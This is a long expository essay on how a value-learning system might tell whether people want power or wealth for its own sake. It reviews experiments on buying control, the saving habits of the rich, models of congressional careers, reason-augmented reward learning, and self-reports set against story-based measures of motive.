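The stakes were tiny. In the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, those who wanted the choice paid the equivalent of about 14 pence on average, and the highest possible price was about 42 pence. People may indulge a whim for 14 pence that they would never indulge for a month's salary. But the power was tiny too, since it covered only a few pounds belonging to two strangers. The desire does seem to respond to the amount of power and its price. The students in the Power Game paid less when they had a narrower range to choose from, and Gidseg's students bought more control when it was cheaper. But these results don't show that a person who gives up 2.5% of £1.67 would also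 give up 2.5% of her salary to be in charge.

The decisions were also anonymous, which removed much of what people might enjoy about power, such as deference and gratitude, and much of what they might dread, such as resentment. Gidseg tested a small part of this by telling some students that their partner would later see their instructions and their decision. This had no detectable effect on how much control they bought. But the partner never learned who they were, whereas the nurses on Ruth's ward know who assigned them night shifts.

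People may also bring a useful habit into the laboratory. Keeping control of a decision is usually useful in ordinary life, and someone who has learned this may do it even when it is pointless, without valuing power as an end. The charity version is evidence against a general habit of this kind, since students readily gave up the decision there, but it doesn't rule out a narrower habit of keeping power over other people. Such a habit could also be an early stage of what Mill described, in which people come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it for its uses.

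Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their study cannot compare the strength of the two motives. This is because the design makes power useless in order to measure any remaining desire for it. Someone who would pay 14 pence for useless power might seek office almost entirely for the sake of a clinic, or hardly at all for that reason.

They also argue that their estimate is probably a lower bound, because they defined power narrowly and because people may enjoy power more when it is also useful. Both points are reasonable, but imperfect indifference raises the estimate. The argument also concerns how much people value power, not how many value it enough to change their careers. The share who do could be far below 41%.

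### What a learner could start from

The earlier example of a town of 1,000 people assumed that 5% had a terminal desire for power. A learner might seem justified in replacing this with about 40%. If 90% of the people with this desire sought office and 60% of the others did, 360 office-seekers would have the desire and 360 would not, so a given office-seeker would have a 50% chance of having it.

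But the 90% figure depends on a desire strong enough to send many more people into politics, and the experiments don't show that 40% of people have a desire that strong. A desire worth a few pence might raise the share who seek office from 60% to 62%. Then 248 office-seekers would have the desire and 360 would not, so the chance that an office-seeker has it would be 41%, about where the learner started. Even when the learner was right that an office-seeker had some terminal desire for power, that desire would rarely be why she stood.

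The learner should therefore treat the desire for power as a quantity, the κ in the formula for Greta's choices, rather than as something a person either has or lacks. A reasonable starting point is that κ is close to zero for 40 to 50% of people, above zero for about 30 to 40%, and below zero for roughly 5 to 20%. The learner should allow for negative values, because ruling them out would make it overestimate the average and misunderstand people who would rather not be in charge. It should also remain very uncertain about how large κ is when the stakes are as high as those in a career, because the experiments provide little evidence about that.

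These proportions come from students and people who take online surveys. People who enjoy power may be more likely to seek it, so the desire could be more common among mayors and managers, but none of these experiments compared officeholders with anyone else. The learner also can't easily narrow the estimate from a person's background, because Gidseg found that personality and demographic details barely helped predict what a student would do with control over someone else.

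A learner might find the method more useful than the percentages. Suppose Ruth is helping a neighbouring ward and thinks two of its possible rotas are equally good. Her assistant could ask whether she would stay half an hour late to choose between them herself, or let a colleague choose. The ward can't be her own, because the rota would then affect her own nights, and the staff shouldn't know who chose. If she stayed, the assistant would have some evidence that she likes deciding for other people, but it wouldn't know whether that was part of why she became a manager.

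## Long-run records of wealth and office

The laboratory experiments involved a few pence and lasted a few minutes. Economists have also studied decisions people make over a lifetime, such as how much of a fortune to spend and when to leave Congress. They can't remove the uses of money or office as an experimenter can, so they try to work out how much of people's behavior those uses explain and what might explain the rest.

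### Why the rich keep saving

In the standard life-cycle model, people save while they work so that they can spend when they retire. Money is purely a means in this model, and a person who knew when she would die would plan to have nothing left. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that the model can't explain how the richest American households behave. Even with realistic uncertainty about the future, it predicts far less wealth for the richest 1% than they have. Making the simulated people more patient narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

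The model also implies that rich people should be spending down their wealth fairly quickly by age 80, but Carroll found no noticeable fall in wealth among the richest 1%. The richest 1% also relied little on annuities, which pay an income until death and so let people spend everything without outliving their money. If home equity and state pensions are counted as annuities, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, compared with only 10% for the richest 1%.

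Suppose Walter is 82, has $20 million and still spends less than his income. He may fear years of expensive nursing care, want his daughters to have the money, or simply like being rich. Or he may like the standing and power that wealth gives him, such as the ability to decide which local charities survive.

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, also found that saving rates rise strongly with lifetime income, but they consider this consistent with people saving as a precaution and to leave bequests. Carroll doubts that bequests are the main motive of the very rich, because childless people should then spend more freely in old age. Almost none of the wealthy, childless old people in his surveys said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with 23% of those with children. The surveys included few such people, but tax records of people who died in 1982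 also fit his view, since the childless left about as much on average as parents did.

Carroll's alternative is to give wealth its own place in the reward function. In his simplest version, a person has lifetime wealth w, spends c and keeps the rest. Her total reward is

−1/c + ln(w − c + 1)

The first term is her reward from spending, and the second is her reward from the wealth she keeps. She chooses c to maximize the total, but can't spend more than she has. The units are arbitrary.

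| Lifetime wealth | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

All four rows use the same reward function. The person with a wealth of 1 also likes keeping money, but she gets more reward from spending it, so a learner would find no sign of this desire in her records. As people get richer, the reward from further spending falls faster than the reward from further wealth, and the desire begins to affect what they do.

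A large fortune is weak evidence of a strong desire for money. Carroll points out that a modest liking for wealth is enough to produce one, as long as that liking fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending. When Carroll wrote, Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion. At a return of 10% a year, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last to stop getting richer.

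The second term in the formula could represent motives other than a love of money. Carroll considers several, including power, status, pride in one's work and plans for a charitable foundation, and concludes that they would all have virtually the same effect on saving. An economist who only wants to predict how much Walter will save can ignore the difference. But an assistant helping him decide whether to give $15 million to a hospital needs to know whether he has been saving for something like the hospital or would hate to part with the money.

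Walter's other decisions could help narrow down his motives. If he wants his daughters to have the money, he would probably give them part of it now when that would reduce the tax, rather than hold on to it as he would if he liked having it. In *Utility from Accumulation*, Kaplow (2009) models gifts, bequests and annuities when people enjoy holding wealth, and finds that this enjoyment helps explain conduct that otherwise looks like a mistake. But Walter might also refuse to make early gifts because he fears nursing bills, or because his daughters visit more often while the will is unsigned. A tax that halved every fortune would help distinguish a desire for status from a love of money, since it would reduce Walter's wealth without changing his rank among the rich.

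### Money in a locked box

Middle-class savers present a similar problem. In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the wish to leave a bequest from the fear of ending up in publicly funded care. In the United States, Medicaid pays for nursing care once a person has used up nearly all her own money. Someone who dreads a Medicaid nursing home will save to avoid it. If she dies without needing care, her heirs get the money, whether or not she was saving for them.

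Their model uses one number for the strength of the bequest motive and another for how bad a year in Medicaid care would be. A healthy woman of 65 with an income of $25,000 and savings of $80,000 might spend only $12,000 a year because she cares a lot about leaving money to her heirs and little about avoiding Medicaid care, or the reverse. Her spending gives the learner one equation with two unknowns, as Mara's decision to stand for office did.

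To get a second equation, Ameriks and colleagues put hypothetical choices to 938 older Americans, most of them retired, in a 2006 internet survey. In one, the respondent wins $100,000 and must divide it between two locked boxes. Money in the first can pay only for private long-term care. Money in the second goes to her heirs when she dies, and she can neither touch it nor tell them about it. Without the locks, she could set aside the whole prize for her heirs and spend more of her other savings. About 32% of respondents divided the $100,000 equally, but only 17% did so when the prize was $250,000.

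In another question, respondents imagined that they were 85 and alone, with $200,000 and one year to live, which they had to spend in a nursing home. They could use Medicaid and leave all $200,000, or pay $50,000 for private care and leave $150,000. They were told that Medicaid care was worse on average, and 83% chose private care.

A woman may save to pay for care or to leave a bequest, so her spending shows roughly how strong the two motives are together. Her answers show their relative strength, since money for care can't go to her heirs. Combining spending with answers gave a single estimate of each motive for 238 of the 268 unmarried people in the main analysis. A bequest motive at or near zero could have explained the spending of more than 90% of them. With the answers included, over a quarter had a strong bequest motive, above 40 on the model's scale. In a simplified example, a retiree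 with $200,000 and an income of $30,000 would leave $116,000 if her bequest motive was 5 on this scale and $397,000 if it was 50.

The estimates also weaken an argument like Carroll's about childless people. Ameriks and colleagues found that people with and without children spent at similar rates, but that childless people feared Medicaid more, perhaps because they had no family to fall back on. People who save similarly can therefore have different motives. This matters less for Walter, who could pay for private care at $50,000 a year for four centuries.

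The answers look mostly sensible. On average, people without children put 68.5% of the $100,000 into the box for care, compared with 51.5% for people with children. But answers to the two kinds of question were only weakly correlated, at about 0.27. Some mismatch is reasonable, because a rich woman who dreads Medicaid may still leave the whole prize to her heirs if she can already afford private care. The model also assumes that everyone is equally averse to risk, so what it measures as one of the two motives may actually be general caution.

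A bigger limitation for the study of power is that the model has no separate term for enjoying being rich. It includes a reward for whatever a person leaves at death, and Carroll notes that this can have the same mathematical form as a reward for wealth itself. Walter's saving would therefore appear in the model as a strong bequest motive even if he disliked his daughters. The locked boxes wouldn't correct this, because neither lets him simply keep the money.

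It might help to add a third box for money that Walter could look at but never spend, lend or leave to anyone, and that nobody else knows about. Putting money there would suggest that he wants wealth for itself. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since his pleasure in being rich might depend on knowing that he could spend the money. The survey didn't include such a box, and this proposal is an inference from the design.

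*Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018) uses real insurance decisions instead of hypothetical ones. Few middle-class and richer retirees buy long-term care insurance, yet they spend their savings slowly. Lockwood found that models without bequest motives can explain either fact but not both. Someone who saves only out of fear should find insurance attractive, because it would let her spend more while she is well. If she also wants to leave money, she gives up less by saving, since her heirs get whatever she doesn't need. But the same reasoning applies to someone who enjoys having the money, so insurance decisions can't be used to tell her apart from someone who cares about her heirs.

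It is sometimes possible to serve people without knowing their motives. *Internet Appendix for "The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?"* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2011) describes how Vanguard, the investment company that paid for the survey, used the results to develop a retirement fund. The fund makes regular payments but leaves the capital available, so a customer can keep it for nursing care or for her heirs without having to say which. An assistant could serve Walter in the same way while he is alive, but his money will have to go somewhere when he dies.

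### What politicians get from office

Downs treated politicians as people who want office for its income, prestige and power. In *A Political Economy Model of Congressional Careers*, Diermeier, Keane and Merlo (2005) tried to measure how much of that appeal comes from income. They collected data on the careers of 1,899 members of the US Congress who first entered between 1947 and 1993, including what many of them earned in their first job after leaving.

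In their model, a member of the House of Representatives decides every two years whether to seek re-election, run for the Senate or leave. A senator makes a similar decision. Anyone who leaves can take a private job, take another political job or retire. Apart from random changes in taste, the value of staying in Congress for another two years is

salary + general reward + (chance of a major achievement × its value) + value of later choices

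The general reward covers whatever members get from serving besides their salary. The achievement term applies only to achievers, one type of member in the model.

Suppose a senator earns $120,000 and could earn $250,000 in a private job. If she is indifferent between the two, and we ignore the future, her seat must give her non-monetary rewards worth $130,000 a year. Diermeier and colleagues use a model to do this calculation for whole careers. They use the salaries of former members to estimate what each member could earn elsewhere, and past elections to estimate her chance of winning. In the model, a degree changes a member's outside pay but not her chance of re-election, and a good year for her party does the reverse, so the researchers can see how members respond to each. They then choose the values for the non-monetary rewards that best fit the members' decisions.

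| Non-monetary reward | Decisions that help identify it | Estimate, in 1995 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Serving in the Senate | Staying when money favours leaving | Over $200,000 a year |
| Serving in the House | Staying when money favours leaving | About $20,000 a year |
| A major House committee | Staying more often with a committee seat than without one | About $14,000 a year more |
| A major legislative achievement | Staying more often when an achievement is likely | About $340,000 in the House and $400,000 in the Senate |
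| A political job after Congress | Choosing it over better-paid private work | About $90,000 a year |

Compared with the average congressional salary of about $120,000, the general reward is large for senators but small for representatives, for whom the margin of error includes zero.

None of these figures measures how much politicians value power itself. *Money, Political Ambition, and the Career Decisions of Politicians* (Keane and Merlo, 2007) quotes a distinction that the sociologist Max Weber drew in 1918 between living "off" politics, as a source of income, and living "for" it. In Weber's account, someone who lives for politics may either enjoy having power or find meaning in serving a cause. The paper's model separates income from everything else, so it can distinguish living off politics from living for it. But Mara and Edith both live for politics, and the general reward could reflect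 either one's motive. It could also include prestige, interesting work or a dislike of moving house.

The achievement term may miss people like Mara, although it looks as if it should pick them out. An achievement might be sponsoring a major law or casting a decisive vote, and the model identifies achievers mainly because the same members tend to have several. It assumes that only achievers care about such successes and only they can have them. Someone who spends thirty years fighting for a clinic and never gets it would probably not count as an achiever, so the model would attribute her reason for staying to the general reward. Famous speeches also count as achievements, although a member may value a speech for the fame.

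The committee estimate comes closest to measuring how much members value influence. The major House committees deal with taxes, spending and the rules for debate, and a seat on one doesn't raise a member's salary. But it may bring prestige and a better chance of passing the laws the member wants. The margin of error for this estimate also includes zero.

The model's estimates also show how hard it is to identify the source of a reward. They give representatives a benefit of about $229,000 each time they run for re-election, over five times the general reward for serving the two-year term that follows. Few people can enjoy campaigning that much. Representatives who run win about nine times in ten, so campaigning and serving nearly always go together, as office and the clinic do in Mara's town. The model can separate their rewards mainly by comparing members in safe seats with members who are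 likely to lose. If the benefit really comes from serving, the general reward of a House seat is well over $100,000 a year. Attributing the benefit to serving is an inference from the published estimates.

### A windfall and a shorter career

A change in the law provided a separate test of what a seat is worth. In 1992, 158 members of the House had a last chance to keep their unspent campaign money for personal use, but only if they left Congress. Diermeier and colleagues report that 33 left, with an average of about $307,000 in their campaign funds, and 125 ran again, giving up the chance to keep an average of about $235,000.

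The offer changed what members would gain by leaving without changing the office, so it is a good way to measure the total value of a seat. The estimate still depends heavily on how much an extra dollar is assumed to matter to richer people. Groseclose and Milyo (1999) estimated that a seat was worth about $3 million to a typical member if an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but only about $250,000 if every dollar counts the same. Both assumptions fit the members' decisions almost equally well. These members had turned down the same offer throughout the 1980s, so they probably valued their seats more than most members did. For comparison, a House seat is worth about $616,000 in Diermeier and colleagues' model.

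Even an exact total would include future salary, later job prospects and every non-monetary reward, so a member who gave up $235,000 to stay in office may have been waiting to pass a bill.

In later work on the same model, Keane and Merlo found that a 20% cut in congressional pay would shorten the average congressional career by 14%, although it would not drive out achievers more than other members. They examined more outcomes than Diermeier and colleagues, who had concluded that a 20% raise would have little effect on members' careers, and rejected that conclusion.

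Both papers also simulate term limits. Limits of four terms in the House and two in the Senate reduce the value of a House seat by about 40%. Keane and Merlo found that term limits affect achievers and other members to a similar extent. These simulations can't provide new evidence about motives, because their results follow from rewards the researchers had already estimated. Real term limits might not reveal much about motives either, because a shorter career is a loss to a member whether she wants to gain power, win prestige or get a clinic built.

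A change in party control would probably be more informative. When a party loses its majority, its members keep their seats, salaries and titles but lose much of their influence over new laws. Mara and Greta would then have more reason to leave, but Edith, who wants the office itself, would not. A learner that compared retirements before and after such changes could estimate how much members value the office itself, though some may stay because they expect their party to win next time.

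### When the means has become an end

So far, these methods have assumed that a person wants the same things throughout her career, but Mill thought that a means can become an end. In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport named the general idea "functional autonomy", in which a motive continues after the need it first served has gone.

Some lives seem to fit this description. Carroll quotes the historian Frederic Cople Jaher on the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. A learner that stopped watching Carnegie at that point might conclude that money had become an end for him. But he gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died. He may have found a new use for money, or loved it for a while and then stopped, and his financial records are consistent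 with both.

A person can also go on accumulating something without wanting it. *Overearning* (2013), by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and colleagues, describes experiments on whether people earn more than they need. According to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*, the researchers deliberately made the task artificial to remove the sensible reasons for earning more. In one experiment, people earned chocolates by listening to a harsh noise and ate them in a later phase. Some could earn chocolates at a much higher rate than others.

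According to HuffPost, the high earners predicted that they could eat 3.75 chocolates on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. The low earners earned fewer than they thought they could eat, yet both groups listened to the noise for about as long. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, which means working until tired rather than until one has enough. They found that people did this even when it made them less happy.

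A learner that watched only the high earners might infer that they valued having chocolates for its own sake. But the low earners stopped after about the same amount of work, with far fewer chocolates, which makes that explanation less likely. The experiment is better evidence of a habit than of the change Mill described, which may take decades. Someone who keeps earning out of habit might be relieved if her employer made her stop, while someone who has come to love money would feel a loss.

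Nora, who was saving for a year with the cello, shows why the difference matters. Having the money was at first worth −1 a year to her because she worried about it. Suppose that after fifteen years of watching the balance grow, she has come to enjoy having it. If that enjoyment is worth more than 1.25 a year, keeping the money forever now gives her a higher average reward than repeatedly saving and spending it. A learner that infers a terminal desire for money would then be right about Nora today, but not about why she started saving. If she is only saving from habit, it would be wrong about both.

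To detect the change, a learner needs to see her choose at different ages in situations where more money is no longer useful to her. For example, she might turn down overtime at thirty when she has no use for the pay, but accept it at sixty. Most records contain few such choices from early in life, because young people still have many uses for money. A learner that relies on choices made near retirement, and assumes that people's desires never change, will attribute the desires of the old to the young. It might then advise a thirty-year-old to save for the pleasure of being rich when she only wants a deposit on a flat.

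The advice could also help create the desire. If Nora's assistant wrongly assumes that she loves money, it may keep her saving for so long that she comes to love it. Its description of her would then be accurate, and her later choices would not reveal the original mistake.

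## What people say about their reasons

Nora's assistant could have avoided its mistake by asking her, when she first began to save, what the money was for. A learner can ask a thirty-year-old what she would want if money stopped being useful to her, even though she may not face that choice for decades, but it then has to decide how much to trust her answer.

### Following the reasons until they stop

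According to the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people's values form chains, because people want many things for the difference those things make to something else. The paper writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to a person for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference she expects o to make to another outcome x that she cares about:

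Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The first bracket is what she expects if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't. The probabilities are her own beliefs, which may be wrong.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose a winter with flu is worth −100 to her and a winter without it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, so if she doesn't like vaccination for its own sake, being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A value function depends only on the risk she has left, without subtracting the value of going unvaccinated, so it would give the vaccinated Miriam the same value whether or not she had been immune before.

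A learner that observes Miriam getting her flu shot may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This is wrong, and it leaves the learner with no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. It couldn't predict, for instance, that she would rather not share a taxi with a sneezing colleague.

Ruth's promotion has the same structure. If we leave out the yearly rewards, we can say that the manager's post is worth −1 to her for its own sake and a safe night rota is worth 10. She thinks the ward has a 90% chance of getting the rota if she is manager and a 20% chance if she isn't. The impact of the post is therefore 9 − 2 = 7, and its total value to her is 7 − 1 = 6. The post might also be worth 6 to Owen, but entirely for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx objects to describing people with a single utility number for each outcome, since that number can't show that someone wants one thing because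 of another.

Asking people why they want a post can show whether they want power for its own sake. Ruth says she wants the post so she can change the rota, and she wants to change the rota because exhausted nurses make mistakes at night. If someone asks why the mistakes matter, she says that patients get hurt, and she probably has nothing to add. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. Owen runs out of reasons much sooner, after saying that he likes running things.

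If the learner stops asking too early, it will mistake the next means in the chain for an end. It might record the rota as Ruth's end and keep campaigning for it after the hospital has hired enough night staff to make it unnecessary.

De Font-Reaulx hopes that a learner could often fill in a chain without asking. Most of us are confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though we have never seen the cousin near one. Similarly, someone who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. This works because hardly anyone enjoys vaccination, so r(o) is close to zero, but a learner can't assume the same about holding office. The formula lets the learner record Edith's love of office separately from Mara's use for it, but the learner still needs evidence to tell which of them it is dealing with.

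### Teaching a machine with reasons

Three research teams have recently tried to improve on bare comparisons. Two attached a reason to each choice, and the third chose its questions more carefully.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to judge clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to handle the larger of two cubes. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was always red during training, so a learner told only which clip was better could conclude that the robot should choose the red cube. Colour and size went together in these clips, as office and the clinic do in Mara's town.

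The researchers then attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method turns this sentence into a direction in the space where the learner represents the clips. It splits each clip's score into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the learner to explain the choice with the first part while keeping the remainders equal. When the researchers swapped the colours, a learner trained this way on two tasks chose the right clip 82% of the time in the picking task, against 60% for a learner without reasons. With camera images instead of exact positions, the figures were 71% and 17%, evidently because the learner without reasons had learned to look for red.

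The learner still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons attached. How it uses the reasons matters. A simpler method that just gave it the reasons as an extra thing to score reached 62%, hardly better than giving it no reasons.

The reasons in that study came from a computer program and were always true, whereas Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from people in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. For 350 pairs of routes driven by a simulated off-road robot, people picked the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The learner had to predict both the choices and the reasons. Robots trained partly on the resulting reward reached their goal safely 73.3% of the time, up from 66.7% without reasons. Penalising large or jumpy rewards, an ordinary technical fix, helped at least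 as much, raising success to 75% without reasons and 78.3% with them. When the researchers doubled the weight of the learned reward, the penalty alone did best.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how a robot can choose what to ask the person teaching it. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot estimates which considerations the person neglected, discards what it had inferred about those, and asks the person to compare movements that differ mainly in them. It can also tell the person what it is unsure about. In simulation, targeting the questions this way improved the result by an average of 13% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and the explanations of the robot's uncertainty each helped, and combining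 them helped more.

The explanations had a drawback. When a simulated person attended only to the neglected consideration, the robot couldn't learn how to weigh it against the others, and one human participant was unsure how much to prioritise it. If Ruth's assistant asked her to think only about being in charge, it might learn that she enjoys it a little, but not that she would trade it for the rota at once.

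None of these experiments involved human ambition. A person who prefers the larger cube knows why and has no reason to be embarrassed about it.

### Motives read from text

When someone hasn't explained her motives, a language model can guess at them from what she has written or what others have written about her. *MotiveBench* (2025) tested models on this kind of reasoning and found that larger models did much better than small ones, which often gave superficial answers. The models it tested are now old. Newer ones seem to err instead by judging people too favorably.

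In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about Stephan, who learns that colleagues at his insurance company have given customers misleading advice. In different versions he keeps quiet, reports it internally, or goes to the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the version, 8.5 to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. At most 1% of the answers from Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, mentioned such a wish. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93%.

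Four of Anthropic's Claude models showed a similar tendency in a second story, about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraudulent bills. The models rated the doctor as less self-interested and less intent on harm than people did. Wu and Shi also compared Gemma's ratings with readings of its internal activity to check whether it inferred bad motives but left them out of its answers. They found no sign of this, but Gemma's ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal readings.

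A learner built on such a model might make the opposite of the mistake about Ruth and take Owen for a reformer, because his application letter naturally talks about patients. This is a guess, since wanting to run a ward is very different from wanting to harm a colleague, and the pattern may not extend that far. The human answers also don't show what the right answer was, since Stephan is fictional and people may be too cynical. But the effect of the grudge suggests that the learner should give the model both Owen's letter and facts about his situation, such as that he has left the old rota unchanged for two years.

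### What questionnaires and stories measure

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to ask people about power. Ruth and Owen could both truthfully agree with a statement such as "I would like to be in charge", but for different reasons. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suspected that the questionnaire they used mixed motives in this way. Better wording can separate some of them. *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, for example, distinguishes control over other people's outcomes from control over one's own, although it measures the power people think they have, which may differ from the power they want.

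The psychologist David McClelland had a more basic objection to questionnaires. He and his colleagues held that people can't reliably observe what drives them, so researchers should measure motives without asking about them. In the Picture Story Exercise, which grew out of this idea, people look at pictures of social situations and write an imaginative story about each. Trained coders then search the stories for signs of particular motives. Researchers in this tradition define the power motive as a capacity for getting pleasure from having an impact on others.

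Questionnaire measures and story-based measures hardly agree. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined studies that had used both. For power, the correlation was 0.038 across 20 samples with 2,282 people, with a margin of error from −0.055 to 0.131. A learner that knew someone's questionnaire score could predict almost nothing about that person's story-based score.

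Köllner and Schultheiss favor the explanation that stories and questionnaires measure two separate systems, one driven by feeling and the other by a person's self-image. Another possible explanation is that people hide a wish for power because it sounds domineering, whereas few mind admitting that they want friends or success. The correlations for affiliation and achievement were higher than for power, at 0.116 and 0.139, but they are also tiny, and the margins of error for all three motives overlap, so the data don't show that people are less candid about power.

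Scoring stories used to take experts a long time, which would have made the stories impractical for a learner to use. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes language models, trained on 85,028 sentences, that score them automatically. The models' scores for power agreed with human coders' scores at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a model and the original coders strongly disagreed, new coders agreed with the model 85% of the time. *Motivational Computing* (2026) reports another such model, trained on over 350,000 sentences.

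These models can score a story, but it is still unclear what the score means for someone like Ruth. The power motive is defined in terms of pleasure in the impact itself, so it is close to a terminal desire. But a nurse who has spent years worrying about night shifts might well write about a manager who takes on the hospital board, and a coder would see a character trying to have an impact. Her story could reflect what is on her mind as much as what she enjoys.

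Even when people want impact for its own sake, their behaviour depends partly on what they expect to achieve. Earlier research had found that people whose stories show a strong power motive prefer to deal with submissive-looking people. In two experiments, reported in *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, Stoeckart, Strick and colleagues (2018) found that this preference depends on how useful the choice seems. So a learner couldn't tell from a high power-motive score which posts Owen will want unless it also knew what he expects to be able to do in them.

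### Wanting influence or wanting to be left alone

People may also say they want power when they mostly want nobody to have power over them. The social psychologist Joris Lammers and other researchers examined this in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. Some of the studies measured how people experienced a powerful position, and others changed that experience experimentally. People wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

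The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. If Owen enjoys influence and gets a little more of it, he may want more still, just as Carroll's rich savers go on wanting wealth after they have plenty. The effect of autonomy is harder to explain away, because a person who wanted to command others would have no reason to lose interest on learning that she could arrange her own day. This effect is also hard to attribute to embarrassment, because people hiding a wish to dominate would presumably still have it after gaining some freedom.

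Other findings are consistent with the idea that autonomy satisfies the desire for power. The Association for Psychological Science's *We've Got to Have It Under Control* describes an experiment in which people who had been thinking about being powerless favoured a shop with fifteen versions of a product over one with fewer. Having more choice seemed to make up for having less power. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports a survey of highly educated magazine readers by Lammers and colleagues, with about a thousand responses, in which people in senior jobs were less hungry for power than is commonly thought. This may be because seniority usually brings autonomy, but senior people may also have learned not to sound ambitious.

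In the laboratory, many of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants paid for influence even though their own autonomy was not at stake. The two sets of results are compatible if many people have a weak desire for influence and a much stronger need for autonomy. It would help Ruth's assistant to know whether Ruth would still want to be manager if she could choose her own nights as a staff nurse.

### When to believe the answer

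We have good reasons to doubt what people say about why they want power. Owen may hide his motive. The councillor who stands for a sixth term out of habit may sincerely say that there is still work to do, but have thought of this reason only when somebody asked. And if Mill was right that a means can slowly become an end, a woman who went into politics for the clinic may still give it as her reason long after it has stopped being the main one.

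All three errors tend to favour the respectable answer, so the learner should give it less weight than an embarrassing one. Suppose 90 people have just become ward managers, of whom 60 resemble Ruth and 30 resemble Owen. All 60 who resemble Ruth mention the patients, and so do 24 of those who resemble Owen. The other 6 admit that they like being in charge. If a manager mentions the patients, the chance that she resembles Owen falls only from 33% to 24/84, or about 29%, so the learner gains little by asking. If she says she likes being in charge, the learner can be nearly certain that she resembles Owen.

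More specific questions should work better than "why?". The assistant could ask Ruth whether she would still want the post if it left her pay, her control over her own shifts and everything else she cares about unchanged. It could also ask whether she would be content for a colleague to become manager and bring in the same rota. These questions pose the takeover and the petition from Mara's town as hypotheticals, much like the locked boxes that Ameriks and colleagues asked retirees about. Someone like Owen can still give false answers, but he has to commit to a prediction about what he would do.

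Later events can test such predictions. If some hospitals move their rotas to the finance department, the learner can compare managers who said they would step down in that case with managers who said they would stay. If both groups step down equally often, their answers did not help predict what they would do. If most of the first group step down and most of the second stay, the learner can use those rates in place of the invented ones in the calculation above. The method needs records from many people, because one manager may stay for a pension or step down because of a bad back. The results may also not hold for other people, since those whose jobs have changed may be more or less candid.

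Asking the same person again some years later would help detect the change Mill described. If Ruth says at thirty that she would give up a post that gave her no influence over the rota, and at fifty that she would keep it, the learner has evidence that her desires have changed, though she may instead have become more honest. Her career alone might never provide that evidence.

How candid people are will also depend on what they think the system will do with their answers. Owen has good reason to tell his own assistant that he loves running a ward, because it can then look for a more senior job for him. He has much less reason to tell a hospital board, or an assistant whose designer filters out any desire for power it detects.
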